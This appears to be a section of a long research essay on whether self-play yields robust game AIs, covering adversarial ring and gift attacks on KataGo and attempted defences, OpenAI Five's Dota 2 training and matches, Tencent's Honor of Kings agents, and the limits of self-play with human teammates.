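Deeper search does help. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made its losing mistake at 1,600 visits. But the attacker adapted as it trained against deeper search. The average gap between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4, which put the capture further out of the search's reach. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it did not find a correct move even with a billion.

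These figures give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the players swap colours so that the value of the game is zero, a program that loses 97.3% of its games averages about −0.95. Its exploitability is therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. A program that always resigned would have an exploitability of 1, so it also matters how the attack works and how much effort it takes.

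The attacker is a bad Go player. Wang and colleagues let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The first attacker was even weaker. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, lists two games it lost to a researcher by more than 250 points each. So a novice beats the attacker, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats everyone else, including the novice.

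Such a cycle should be rare under the spinning-top picture, but most of the evidence for that picture came from ordinary search programs, which would not have found an attacker like this one. The picture may still hold among players who are trying to play good Go, but a developer cannot infer from it that a very highly rated program is safe against a very low-rated player.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

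In a typical game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 90% before move 10, because the attacker's opening is poor. Around move 20, the attacker places a small square of stones that look dead. The attacker plays elsewhere near the edges, so KataGo takes the centre and builds a ring around the square. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo can still save its stones with a simple move as late as move 188, but it plays elsewhere. In many games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

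Wu suggests that the network may overcount the liberties of a group that forms a ring. If it estimates liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone, it would count each liberty once in a chain with two ends. In a ring, a total can travel all the way round and be added again, so a group with six liberties may look as if it has twelve. In the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, a reader objected that KataGo solves other problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo solves those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

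Wang and colleagues looked for traces of this inside the network. They compared pairs of positions in which a tiny change, such as recolouring one stone, broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. The network's internal values were similar up to its 25th layer. In the 26th, two or three of 256 channels (maps of the board that the layer computes) differed across the whole board. The same channels differed when the researchers gave the same position to this network and to one trained on cyclic positions. A similar small change had no such effect when the ring was already broken.

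The network therefore responds to the ring itself, as Wu's explanation predicts. But those channels may reflect the mistake without causing it. The two networks had begun to diverge several layers earlier, and nobody altered the channels to see whether KataGo's play improved.

### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began to train KataGo against the attack in December 2022. He started about 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked positions in which the attack was under way, and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with a different number of liberties. He later added positions that online players had found, until the share reached a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

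In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The table gives their main results. "Ring" means any attack on a cyclic group.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's search (visits) | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
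| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

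In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo makes a move that lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack quickly becomes less effective once KataGo searches more than about 1,000 visits.

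In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's success rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for only 293 more processor-days, and it beat the May network with a larger, oblong ring. Its results were still improving when they stopped. The new attacker's success rate was 75%, compared with the earlier ring attacker's 65%, but this does not mean that KataGo had become easier to beat, because the two attackers had trained differently.

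The second defence trained KataGo and an attacker alternately for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. This is close to what supporters of purpose-built opponents recommend. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each new attacker and kept beating the earlier ones. It also stayed superhuman, though it lost about 107 Elo points.

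The defended KataGo still lost to attackers it had not trained against. One had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo and had used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, yet it won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its win rate collapsed at 4,096 visits, so the defence had some effect. The ninth attacker in the series, which no version of KataGo had trained against, did better at high visit counts.

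Training the attackers took 5,114 processor-days and training the defenders took 282, so the researchers could train only a few attackers. Every attacker in the series ended up using some kind of ring. Most of them started from an earlier attacker, whereas the main exploiters in AlphaStar's league kept restarting from the imitated policy. The result is therefore stronger evidence against training with a single line of successive exploiters than against training with a large and varied pool, which nobody has tried on KataGo.

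The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a long ring of stones has to pass through many layers. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board within one layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play until it played at about the level of the best humans. The original attacker, which had not trained against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

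At 512 visits, the transformer gave the losing side of a cyclic position on an 11×11 board a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the original position correctly.

### KataGo since 2024

No published study appears to have attacked a KataGo network later than the one from May 2024. That month the project also began releasing a larger and stronger kind of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. KataGo's 2025 release notes announce new training-data generation, and its *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) is mainly a maintenance release. Neither headline mentions cyclic groups. The project publishes its networks separately from these releases and has kept training them, so a current network may be harder to attack. The 2024 win rates may therefore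 no longer hold, but the weakness may remain.

Newer methods may find faults with less work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations that an agent handles badly without training an attacker. Its search collects many different situations instead of perfecting one. That could relieve the shortage of varied attacks, but a bad situation is an exploitable weakness only if an opponent can bring it about. For example, Wang and colleagues built by hand a Go position that a person can win by following a simple rule. KataGo, playing the winning side against itself, lost it 40% of the time, but a real opponent might never be able to reach that position.

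### Self-play, the network or the fixed policy

The first evidence against self-play is that the weakness is widespread. Tseng and colleagues list five other strong programs that lose to the same attack, and all of them probably share KataGo's basic training method. Cyclic groups are very uncommon in normal play, so either missing coverage or shared error could produce this failure.

More self-play did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues tracked the transformer and a small convolutional program during training and found that both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got stronger at ordinary Go. Wang and colleagues suggest a possible reason in their analysis of a related attack. A very early version of KataGo often escaped because it made cautious moves when far ahead, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. A stronger program wastes fewer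 moves, and if the copies it trains against never carry out the threat, training does not reward that kind of caution.

Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo kept losing after it had trained on cyclic positions. A person sees all the ring attacks as one trick with one answer, which is to capture the stones inside before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo learned that answer for the rings in its training games but often failed to apply it to a ring of another size or with a different group inside. This failure to generalise suggests that the problem lies partly in the network, as the trouble with parity did in Nim.

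The transformer result rules out convolution as a necessary cause of the weakness. Neural networks in general could still be responsible, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer or some other design might cope. They also cite a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network that was more robust than a convolutional network alone but still vulnerable. In Nim, researchers could separate the effects of self-play from those of the network by replacing the network with a table, which is impossible in Go. A practical alternative would be to train the same network without self-play, for instance on a large set of human games, and then attack it. Neither study did this. On the present evidence, self-play failed to expose the mistake and the network failed to generalise the correction, but no experiment has measured how much each contributed.

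Another possibility is that neither is the cause. Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so any fixed program must have losing lines, and an attacker with unlimited practice against a frozen copy will eventually find one. A human champion might look just as fragile if an attacker could freeze their mind and play a million games against it. Unlike KataGo, whose weights stay the same, people also change their play after a strange loss.

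This explains why some attack exists, but not why such a crude one works with so little computation. The weakness counts as a blind spot because the attacker won with a small fraction of KataGo's computation and a strategy a beginner could have stopped, rather than by playing better Go. Tseng and colleagues therefore call a program "human-robust" if there is never a moment at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard. The attack also works on programs that the attacker never practised against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though it was still using KataGo's network to predict their replies. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

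If the fixed policy is the problem, a program that kept training while people attacked it might keep up, because learning to beat a known attacker took as little as eight processor-days in one of the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues propose such a defence but did not test it. Both groups also name PSRO and the regularised self-play behind DeepNash as promising, but no one has attacked a Go program trained by either method. The results are therefore evidence against AlphaZero-style self-play as practised in Go, but they do not show whether a different kind of self-play would do better.

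### Would human games have helped?

Training on human games would probably not have prevented the cyclic weakness. Ordinary games contain few large rings and even fewer that come close to capture, and strong players who see the danger deal with it before the position becomes a useful training example. Wu's special positions appeared in roughly one self-play game in 1,250. AlphaGo's collection of 160,000 human games would need about 130 comparable positions to match that rate, and it probably had fewer. KataGo must have trained on thousands of games from such positions, and it still lost to attacks that used new rings.

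Human game records could not have supplied the attack either. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years before 2022, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness in that time. Anchoring training to human play, or starting an exploiter from a policy that imitates humans, would have drawn on players who did not know the attack.

Human knowledge did fix another fault. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. Wu corrected this by starting some self-play games from many of its variations. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from special positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, so it doesn't learn only from games that begin on an empty board. Tseng and colleagues did not have these positions when they trained their transformer, which won two of three games against professionals. In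 the third, Ryan Li opened with the Flying Dagger, took an early lead when the program went wrong, and kept it.

People play the Flying Dagger and have studied it, so their knowledge covers the positions that self-play missed. People could help with rings only after a machine had revealed the problem. In both cases, the useful contribution was a choice of starting positions for self-play, not a large set of human moves to imitate.

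Varied starting positions can also raise a program's general strength. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that became much stronger on 9×9 boards than the main networks after further training on games started from a large sample of 9×9 positions. This result doesn't test resistance to the ring attack, because no ring attacker in either study won with a ring on a board smaller than 11×11.

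### Can people use the attack?

A person can't practise for a million games against a frozen program, but can still learn the attack from the program that found it. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur on both research teams, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. KataGo and Leela Zero both lost to him at 100,000 visits.

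The later defences made this harder but did not stop him. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring. He needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits with the narrower ring that had beaten the same network. The transformer, at 65,536 visits, was the easiest to beat. He could make the gift attack work only when KataGo hardly searched, and he failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The attack depends on balancing KataGo's attention across the whole board more precisely than a person can.

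The objection holds for the gift attack and for opponents who have never heard of the ring. Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match win over KataGo with a two-stone handicap, for example, apparently did not depend on such an attack. But the objection fails for anyone willing to study a few game records, and other players have used the ring to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

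## Does self-play hold up in five-against-five games? The evidence from Dota 2 and Honor of Kings

Go has one player on each side, while Dota 2 and Honor of Kings, Tencent's mobile game of the same type, have five. The minimax argument applies to these two games only if a team of five can act as a single player.

### When a team counts as one player

Suppose two teammates and an opponent each secretly pick 0 or 1. The team scores 1 if the teammates pick the same number and the opponent picks the other, and 0 otherwise. A team that always picks 0 scores nothing once the opponent notices and picks 0 too, so the team has to be unpredictable.

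If the teammates randomise separately, picking 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the team averages $pq$ when the opponent picks 0 and $(1-p)(1-q)$ when the opponent picks 1. Multiplying the two gives

$$pq\,(1-p)(1-q) = p(1-p)\cdot q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{16},$$

so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Two separate fair coins reach that limit. If both teammates instead follow a single coin that the opponent cannot see, they always match, and they differ from the opponent half the time. That secures 1/2, and no plan secures more, because an opponent who picks at random holds any team to 1/2.

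Flipping separate coins is also a Nash equilibrium among the three players, since neither teammate gains by changing alone. Self-play between separate learners can therefore settle on it, leaving the team with half of what it could guarantee with a shared coin. The loss grows with team size. Five teammates who must all match can guarantee only 1/32 with separate coins, compared with 1/2 with a shared one.

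The problem arises only when a team has to be coordinated and unpredictable at the same time. Teammates who follow a fixed plan can coordinate perfectly without a shared source of randomness. In the card game dou dizhu, the two teammates hold different hidden cards, so they share little private information that they could use as such a source.

In OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues used five copies of one network to control a team of five heroes, as Dota 2 calls its characters. Each copy received nearly the same observations as the other four, apart from an input that identified its hero and a few figures such as each unit's distance from that hero. The network pooled a quarter of each copy's processed input across the team before any copy chose an action. Each copy then drew its own action at random.

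The draws were separate, as in the bad case, but the copies could use what they all saw as a shared source of randomness. All five saw how much gold each teammate had, and the other team did not, so a rule such as "attack the top lane if the first hero's gold is an odd number" would let them randomize together. If two teammates' signals agree with probability $a$, and each signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the team in the small game scores $a/2$. Nearly identical observations can therefore be almost as good as identical ones. The copies also saw each other's random moves within about a quarter of a second, so they could base a plan lasting minutes on one of those moves. Separate draws should matter only for choices that several heroes have to make at the same instant.

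Training would favour a shared signal if the network happened to find one, because once one teammate becomes more likely to choose 1 in response to a certain signal, the other gains by doing the same. Berner and colleagues did not test whether the copies learned to coordinate this way. In theory, though, OpenAI Five was much closer to one player than five people would be, so the minimax argument roughly applies to it. The remaining question is whether self-play came anywhere near an equilibrium.

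### The one-against-one bot

OpenAI started with a simpler version of the game, in which one hero fights another. OpenAI (2018) reports that its first agent, in March 2017, defeated scripted bots but "got confused against humans". The developers then randomised the units' health, speed and starting level in training games, and the agent began to beat people. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, the developers increased the randomisation, and the player started to lose.

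Both repairs worked without data from human games. An agent that starts some games slower or weaker than normal reaches positions that two equally matched copies seldom would, so this is an easy way to widen the range of positions it trains on. But the developers learned of both problems only because people played the agent, which had seemed to play well against its existing opponents. The agent also kept training in the meantime, and OpenAI describes no comparison that separates the effect of randomisation from that of extra practice.

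Randomising the units' health and speed did not cover every choice an opponent could make. An agent from the same project lost to Pajkatt when he bought a magic wand early, a purchase that this randomisation would not have produced.

### How OpenAI Five trained

The five-hero agent trained from June 2018 to April 2019. Its network started from random weights and was never trained to imitate human actions. It learned with PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, and did not search ahead.

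In 80% of training games the latest policy played itself. In the other 20% it played an older version, to keep it from forgetting how to beat strategies it no longer used. Each of the $N$ stored versions had a score $q_i$, and the system drew version $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. A loss to the old version left its score alone. A win reduced the score by

$$\frac{\eta}{N p_i}, \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

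If the agent beats version $i$ with probability $x_i$, it draws and beats that version in a share $p_i x_i$ of these games, so the version's score falls by an average of $\eta x_i / N$ per game. The $p_i$ cancels, so this rate depends only on how often the agent beats that version. For example, a pool of 100 might include one version that the agent beats 90% of the time and another that it beats 50% of the time. If both started with the same score and those rates stayed constant, the agent would be about 2.7 times as likely to draw the harder opponent after 25,000 games against the pool. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the prioritised fictitious self-play in AlphaStar's league.

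Unlike AlphaStar's league, the pool contained no exploiters. Every opponent was the current agent or an earlier version of it, and the Smash Bros. agent showed that training against old versions does not protect an agent from tactics that none of them tried. OpenAI relied on changing the game for variety, giving both teams random heroes in each training game, varying their starting gold, speed and strength, and altering the list of items they would buy.

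Some of these changes addressed behaviours that self-play had failed to discover. Roshan is a powerful monster that a team can kill for a valuable item. Early agents were too weak to kill it, learned never to go near it, and would have kept avoiding it even once they were strong enough. The developers randomised its health between zero and the normal value so that even a weak agent sometimes killed it. At another stage, all five agents moved together in one of the three lanes, the paths between the bases, and gave up the resources in the other two. The developers then assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later experiment suggested that this penalty had made little difference.

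### How much of it came from people?

OpenAI said in a June 2018 post that the agent used no human data. The final system had one small exception, which Berner and colleagues disclose in a footnote. To vary the items in training games, the developers sometimes gave a hero an item that people usually buy for it. This exposed the agent to items that human opponents were likely to use, but not to how people used them.

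Far more human knowledge came in through the design of the rewards and the scripts:

| Part of the system | What people supplied | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Points for gold, experience, health, kills, towers and other gains | A small-scale agent rewarded only for the result learned much more slowly |
| Purchases | A fixed order of items for each hero, varied in training | No reported test |
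| Abilities | A fixed order for improving each hero's abilities, varied in training | No reported test |
| Courier and inventory | Scripts that delivered items and chose which to carry | No reported test |
| Lanes | Random assignments, with a penalty for leaving | Little benefit |

The team wrote the reward at the start, using its members' knowledge of the game, and changed it little afterwards. A win was worth 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6, and a hero lost 1 point for dying. The system subtracted the enemy side's average reward, so the two sides could not both gain by cooperating. It also multiplied everything except the reward for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. By minute 40, destroying a barracks was worth about 0.8 points, while a win was still worth 5.

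Another setting, which OpenAI called team spirit, determined how much the heroes shared. If a hero earned $\rho_i$ and the team's average was $\bar{\rho}$, the hero received

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}.$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. At $\tau = 0.3$ the first receives 0.76 and the others 0.06 each, and at $\tau = 1$ all five receive 0.2. A low $\tau$ made early learning easier because each hero's reward was tied more closely to its own actions. OpenAI raised $\tau$ to 1 during training, so by the end all five heroes received the same reward, the team's average.

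Berner and colleagues tested how much the detailed rewards mattered by training an agent on a small scale with a reward only for winning or losing. It reached a rating of 155 on a scale where a random agent has 0, the developers' scripted bot about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. An agent rated about 8 points above its opponent wins 80% of games, so this one beat the bot easily but was far below professional standard. It coordinated fights late in the game but played the opening less well. A similar change had slowed the one-against-one bot's training by about a factor of ten. Its progress partly stalled midway, but it later reached the standard of a semi-professional. Neither experiment shows how well an agent rewarded only for winning would play if trained at full scale.

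Hand-designed rewards can also hide improvements. While debugging, a member of the team found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero raised its win rate against the unchanged version to about 55%. Training had never made this change. Berner and colleagues think this was because the reward stayed about the same even though the agent won more often.

The scripts remove part of the problem that made human games so valuable in StarCraft. AlphaStar had to work out what to build, and it hardly learned to play without human data. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five's purchases were hard-coded, whereas AlphaStar's designers used statistics from human games. OpenAI Five is therefore good evidence that an agent can reach professional standard without imitating human matches, but much weaker evidence for self-play given only the rules and the result, as in AlphaGo Zero.

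OpenAI Five also played a more limited version of Dota 2 than professionals do. Both teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the developers removed several items that let one player control more than one unit. These limits excluded many strategies that people knew but the agent had never encountered.

### From the 2018 losses to the match with OG

Berner and colleagues list the agent's matches against strong teams:

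| Date | Opponents | OpenAI Five's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese star players | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

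The agent lost one game on 5 August, in which the audience had chosen its heroes. It lost two more later that month at The International, the game's world championship. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Against paiN, it recovered some ground in the middle of the game, then lost to what OpenAI calls high-level strategic pushes. Berner and colleagues, drawing on players' comments, describe the early agent's style as risky because it looked for large group fights instead of gathering resources for later. It won in under 20 minutes when it took an early lead, but could not recover once it fell behind.

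The game lengths fit that description. The agent's three wins in August took 17 to 25 minutes, and its five losses took 36 to 52. But the long losses do not prove that the agent was weak late in the game, since a team that has fallen behind can take a long time to lose.

The rules had also changed only four or five days before the first match. Until then each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. These couriers brought a steady supply of healing, and the agent had built its attacking style around them. The developers then switched to the normal rule of one vulnerable courier for the whole team. OpenAI said it did not believe this had caused the losses and blamed too little training, bugs and the remaining scripts. It gave no experiment to support that view, and the agent may not have had enough time to unlearn a style that suited the old rule. The developers had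 also been changing the learning rate hurriedly in the last few days, which Berner and colleagues later listed among the project's "bloopers".

After August the agent won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams. In October it beat Team Lithium in two games that each lasted more than 48 minutes, with heroes fixed in advance, as at The International. It was therefore no longer helpless in long games. People had exposed this weakness, but the developers fixed it without training the agent on human matches.

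No experiment isolates which change fixed the problem. The network had grown from 44 million to 157 million weights within days of the losses, and training had continued. The agent also learned to look further ahead. Its discount factor makes a reward $t$ seconds away count for about $e^{-t/H}$ of its full value, where $H$ is the horizon in seconds. A reward 12 minutes away counts for about 2% at a three-minute horizon and 37% at a 12-minute horizon. When Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, and the gains continued up to the longest horizon they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. An agent with a short horizon has little reason to save resources for late in the game, which may explain the style that players criticised.

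OG lost the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. Both teams chose their heroes from the pool of 17, which suited the agent. That pool allows only 4,900,896 possible match-ups, few enough for the developers to estimate the chance of winning each one before the match, using the agent's predictions. A program then picked the hero that gave the agent the best chance against the strongest replies. After OG's first choice in the opening game, the agent's estimated chance of winning rose from 53% to 65%. OG's players knew the full game of 117 heroes much better than the agent did, but that knowledge was of little use with this pool.

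Despite its record, OpenAI Five was far from an equilibrium. After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and settings. Rerun used about a fifth of the computation and won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96 out of a possible 1 on the scale used earlier for KataGo.

That figure is as high as the one for KataGo against the cyclic attack, but KataGo lost to a program that a beginner could beat, whereas OpenAI Five lost to a successor that was probably better at the whole game. Rerun did not train to find a flaw in OpenAI Five. Its success shows that a player could still be much better than OpenAI Five, which was therefore not close to the safe policy in the minimax argument, even though it played Dota 2 better than the world champions it beat under those rules.

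Rerun's training went wrong when it included Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that enemies can pick up. As the agents began to use it, their rating against fixed opponents fell. With the item banned, they kept improving. The original agent did not have this problem, perhaps because it met the item only after team spirit had reached 1. What a self-play agent learns about part of a game can depend on when that part enters its training.

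### The public Arena

Five days after the agent beat OG, OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. OpenAI held the event, called OpenAI Five Arena, to find out whether inventive players could consistently exploit the agent. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games to 29 teams, which gives the often-quoted win rate of 99.4%.

The figure includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them right after the heroes had been chosen. Without those games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The true rate probably lies between the two, because many teams left when they were losing, but a few left for technical or personal reasons. But the event was open to players of every level, and most opponents were probably far weaker than a professional team.

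The 42 losses are more informative than the win rate. With 29 winning teams, 13 of the losses were repeats, in which a team beat the agent again after having already done so. Chance alone would hardly ever produce that. If the losses had fallen at random among the games, and every team had played about the same number, the expected number of pairs of losses to the same team would be

$$\frac{42 \times 41}{2} \times \frac{1.27}{7{,}256} \approx 0.15.$$

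The figure 1.27 is the number of other games an average team played, out of 7,256 other games. Some teams may have played dozens of games, which would make repeats more likely. But strong players who keep returning are also the most likely to find a weakness.

If the repeat winners used the same trick each time, the agent had a weakness that people could learn to exploit in four days. But they may simply have been very good at Dota 2, in which case their wins are weak evidence of blind spots. Berner and colleagues do not describe the winning games or say how the 13 repeat wins were divided among the teams. One team could have won 14 times, or 13 teams twice each. The Arena results therefore show that the public rarely beat the agent, but not whether anyone had found a reliable way to do it.

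### Two agents for Honor of Kings

Tencent trained one Honor of Kings agent to imitate people and another by self-play, so the two methods can be compared within a single game. The game's rules are close to those of Dota 2.

*Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the imitator, JueWu-SL. It learned from games by the top 1% of players, limited to those in which the player had scored better than 90% of people using the same hero. That left about 120,000 games for each hero. The researchers trained a separate network for each hero to predict both what the player did and where on the map the player would fight next, so that it learned about the player's plan as well as their immediate actions.

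Players spend much of a game walking and little of it attacking towers, so a model trained to imitate the raw game records has few examples to learn from of the moments that decide matches. Ye and colleagues therefore also divided the games into six kinds of scene, such as fighting, attacking towers and moving across the map, and evened out how often each appeared in the training data. A version without this step won only 17% of games against the full version, and a version that did not predict where the player would fight won 31%.

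In November 2018, JueWu-SL played ten games against a team of top-ranked players from Sichuan. It won the first four and then lost two in a row. The human team had started invading the agent's jungle at the beginning of the game. This gave them an early lead in gold and experience, which they protected by staying together. In one of the two losses, the human team made only one more kill than the agent.

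The researchers changed the labels to distinguish the agent's own jungle from the enemy's. They then extracted fights in the home jungle from their human records and trained the network further on those fights. JueWu-SL won the remaining four games, which are too few to show that the jungle problem was permanently fixed. The human records already contained relevant examples, but the agent had not learned enough from them until the researchers knew which ones to emphasise. AlphaStar had likewise remained weak to the cannon rush after training on human games.

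*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a self-play agent that Tencent designed to support many more heroes than OpenAI Five did. Going from 17 heroes to 40 raises the number of possible match-ups from 4.9 million to 214 billion, so an agent that plays them in random order hardly ever sees the same one twice.

The designers solved this with a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that starts easy and gets harder:

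1. Divide the 40 heroes into four groups of ten, and split each group into two fixed teams of five. Train one network on each group by self-play.
2. Train a single new network to reproduce the choices and predictions of those four.
3. Continue self-play with that network, picking heroes at random from all 40.

In step 1, the designers used win rates from human matches to form teams of roughly equal strength, because neither side's heroes would learn much if one side nearly always won. No network imitated human players, but the reward again gave points for gold, kills, damage and towers as well as for winning.

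The curriculum reached the target in 336 hours. An agent trained with random heroes from the start, as OpenAI Five had been, was still 400 Elo points short after 480 hours, so it would win about one game in eleven against an agent at the target. With 20 heroes both methods reached the target, the curriculum in 144 hours and random selection in 192. Berner and colleagues had been more optimistic about random selection. In their test, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But they measured only the beginning of training and tested every agent on a small set of heroes, and they warned that the slowdown might get worse later. The Tencent researchers point out that when OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25 heroes, training became very slow and the agent played worse.

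| | JueWu-SL | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main training data | Human matches | Games against itself |
| Other human input | Labels for players' plans, rebalanced scenes | Hand-designed rewards, human win rates for balancing teams |
| Networks | One per hero | One for all 40 heroes |
| Training | 16 graphics processors for about 36 hours per hero | 320 graphics processors and 35,000 ordinary ones for 336 hours |
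| Strongest opponents over several games | Top-ranked players from Sichuan: 8–2 | Professional teams: 40–2 |

For 40 heroes, the imitator would need about 23,000 GPU hours, compared with roughly 108,000 for the self-play agent, which also needed thousands of CPUs to run its games. Ye and colleagues add that imitation extends easily to new heroes, as long as people have played them well. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning can reach a higher level of play when enough computation is available.

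The match results also favor the self-play agent, which had a better record against stronger opponents. But the two agents never met in a published match, and they differed in network design, computation and date. The comparison also cannot show whether self-play would have gained from starting with what JueWu-SL had learned. Ye and colleagues were working on that combination when they published, and suggested that JueWu-SL could also serve as a training opponent.

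The self-play agent then faced the largest public test of any of these systems. For five days in May 2020, players at about the game's highest rank could challenge it as often as they liked, and Tencent offered an honorary title and in-game rewards to anyone who won. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 games, or 97.7%. Its loss rate was higher than OpenAI Five's in the Arena, but its opponents were much better on average, so the two rates do not show which agent was more robust. The nearly 15,000 losses would be useful for studying blind spots, but the paper gives only the total. It does not show whether players copied a few winning tricks from one another, which would suggest an exploitable weakness, or won with many different styles, which would suggest the agent made ordinary mistakes.

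The paper reports that human teams usually open by spreading their heroes over the three lanes in standard roles, which the agent seldom did. A professional coach called the way it shared out resources "a bit weird but effective" and said that players who tried parts of its style gained slightly more gold and experience at some stages of the game. An unfamiliar style can win games because opponents have not learned to counter it. The professional teams played the agent every week for ten weeks, and Tencent encouraged them to experiment, so some of them may have had time to adapt. A cluster of losses near the end would have suggested that they were starting to adapt, but the paper does not report when the agent's two losses came.

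## Does the answer change when teammates are human?

The Dota 2 and Honor of Kings agents won their matches with copies of themselves as teammates. Replacing one of those copies with a person creates a problem that the minimax argument doesn't cover, because its guarantee applies only to what opponents do.

### An opponent's surprises and a partner's

An opponent's surprises can't push an equilibrium policy below the value of a two-player zero-sum game. In a fully cooperative game, both players receive the same score. Let $J(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average score when the agent plays $\pi$ and its partner plays $\sigma$. If $(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$ is the best joint plan, then

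$$J(\pi^*,\sigma) \le J(\pi^*,\sigma^*) \quad \text{for every } \sigma.$$

A partner who departs from the plan either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. The agent's score with a copy of itself is therefore a maximum, and self-play doesn't limit how far the score can fall with someone else.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give one competitive example and one cooperative example. In the competitive example, the agent chooses a branch that would earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent aims for a shared reward of 8, but its partner chooses the wrong branch and both get 1, the worst result available.

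Cooperation can fail even if neither partner makes a mistake. Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor, and each steps to their own left or their own right. They score 1 if they choose the same side and pass, and 0 if they collide. If an agent steps left with probability $p$ and meets a copy of itself, stepping left succeeds with probability $p$ and stepping right with probability $1-p$. Under the basic policy-gradient rule, the average push towards left is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Self-play therefore magnifies any slight preference the network starts with. One run might start at 51% left and another at 49%:

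| Pair | Average score before training | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| First agent and its copy | 0.5002 | 1 |
| Second agent and its copy | 0.5002 | 1 |
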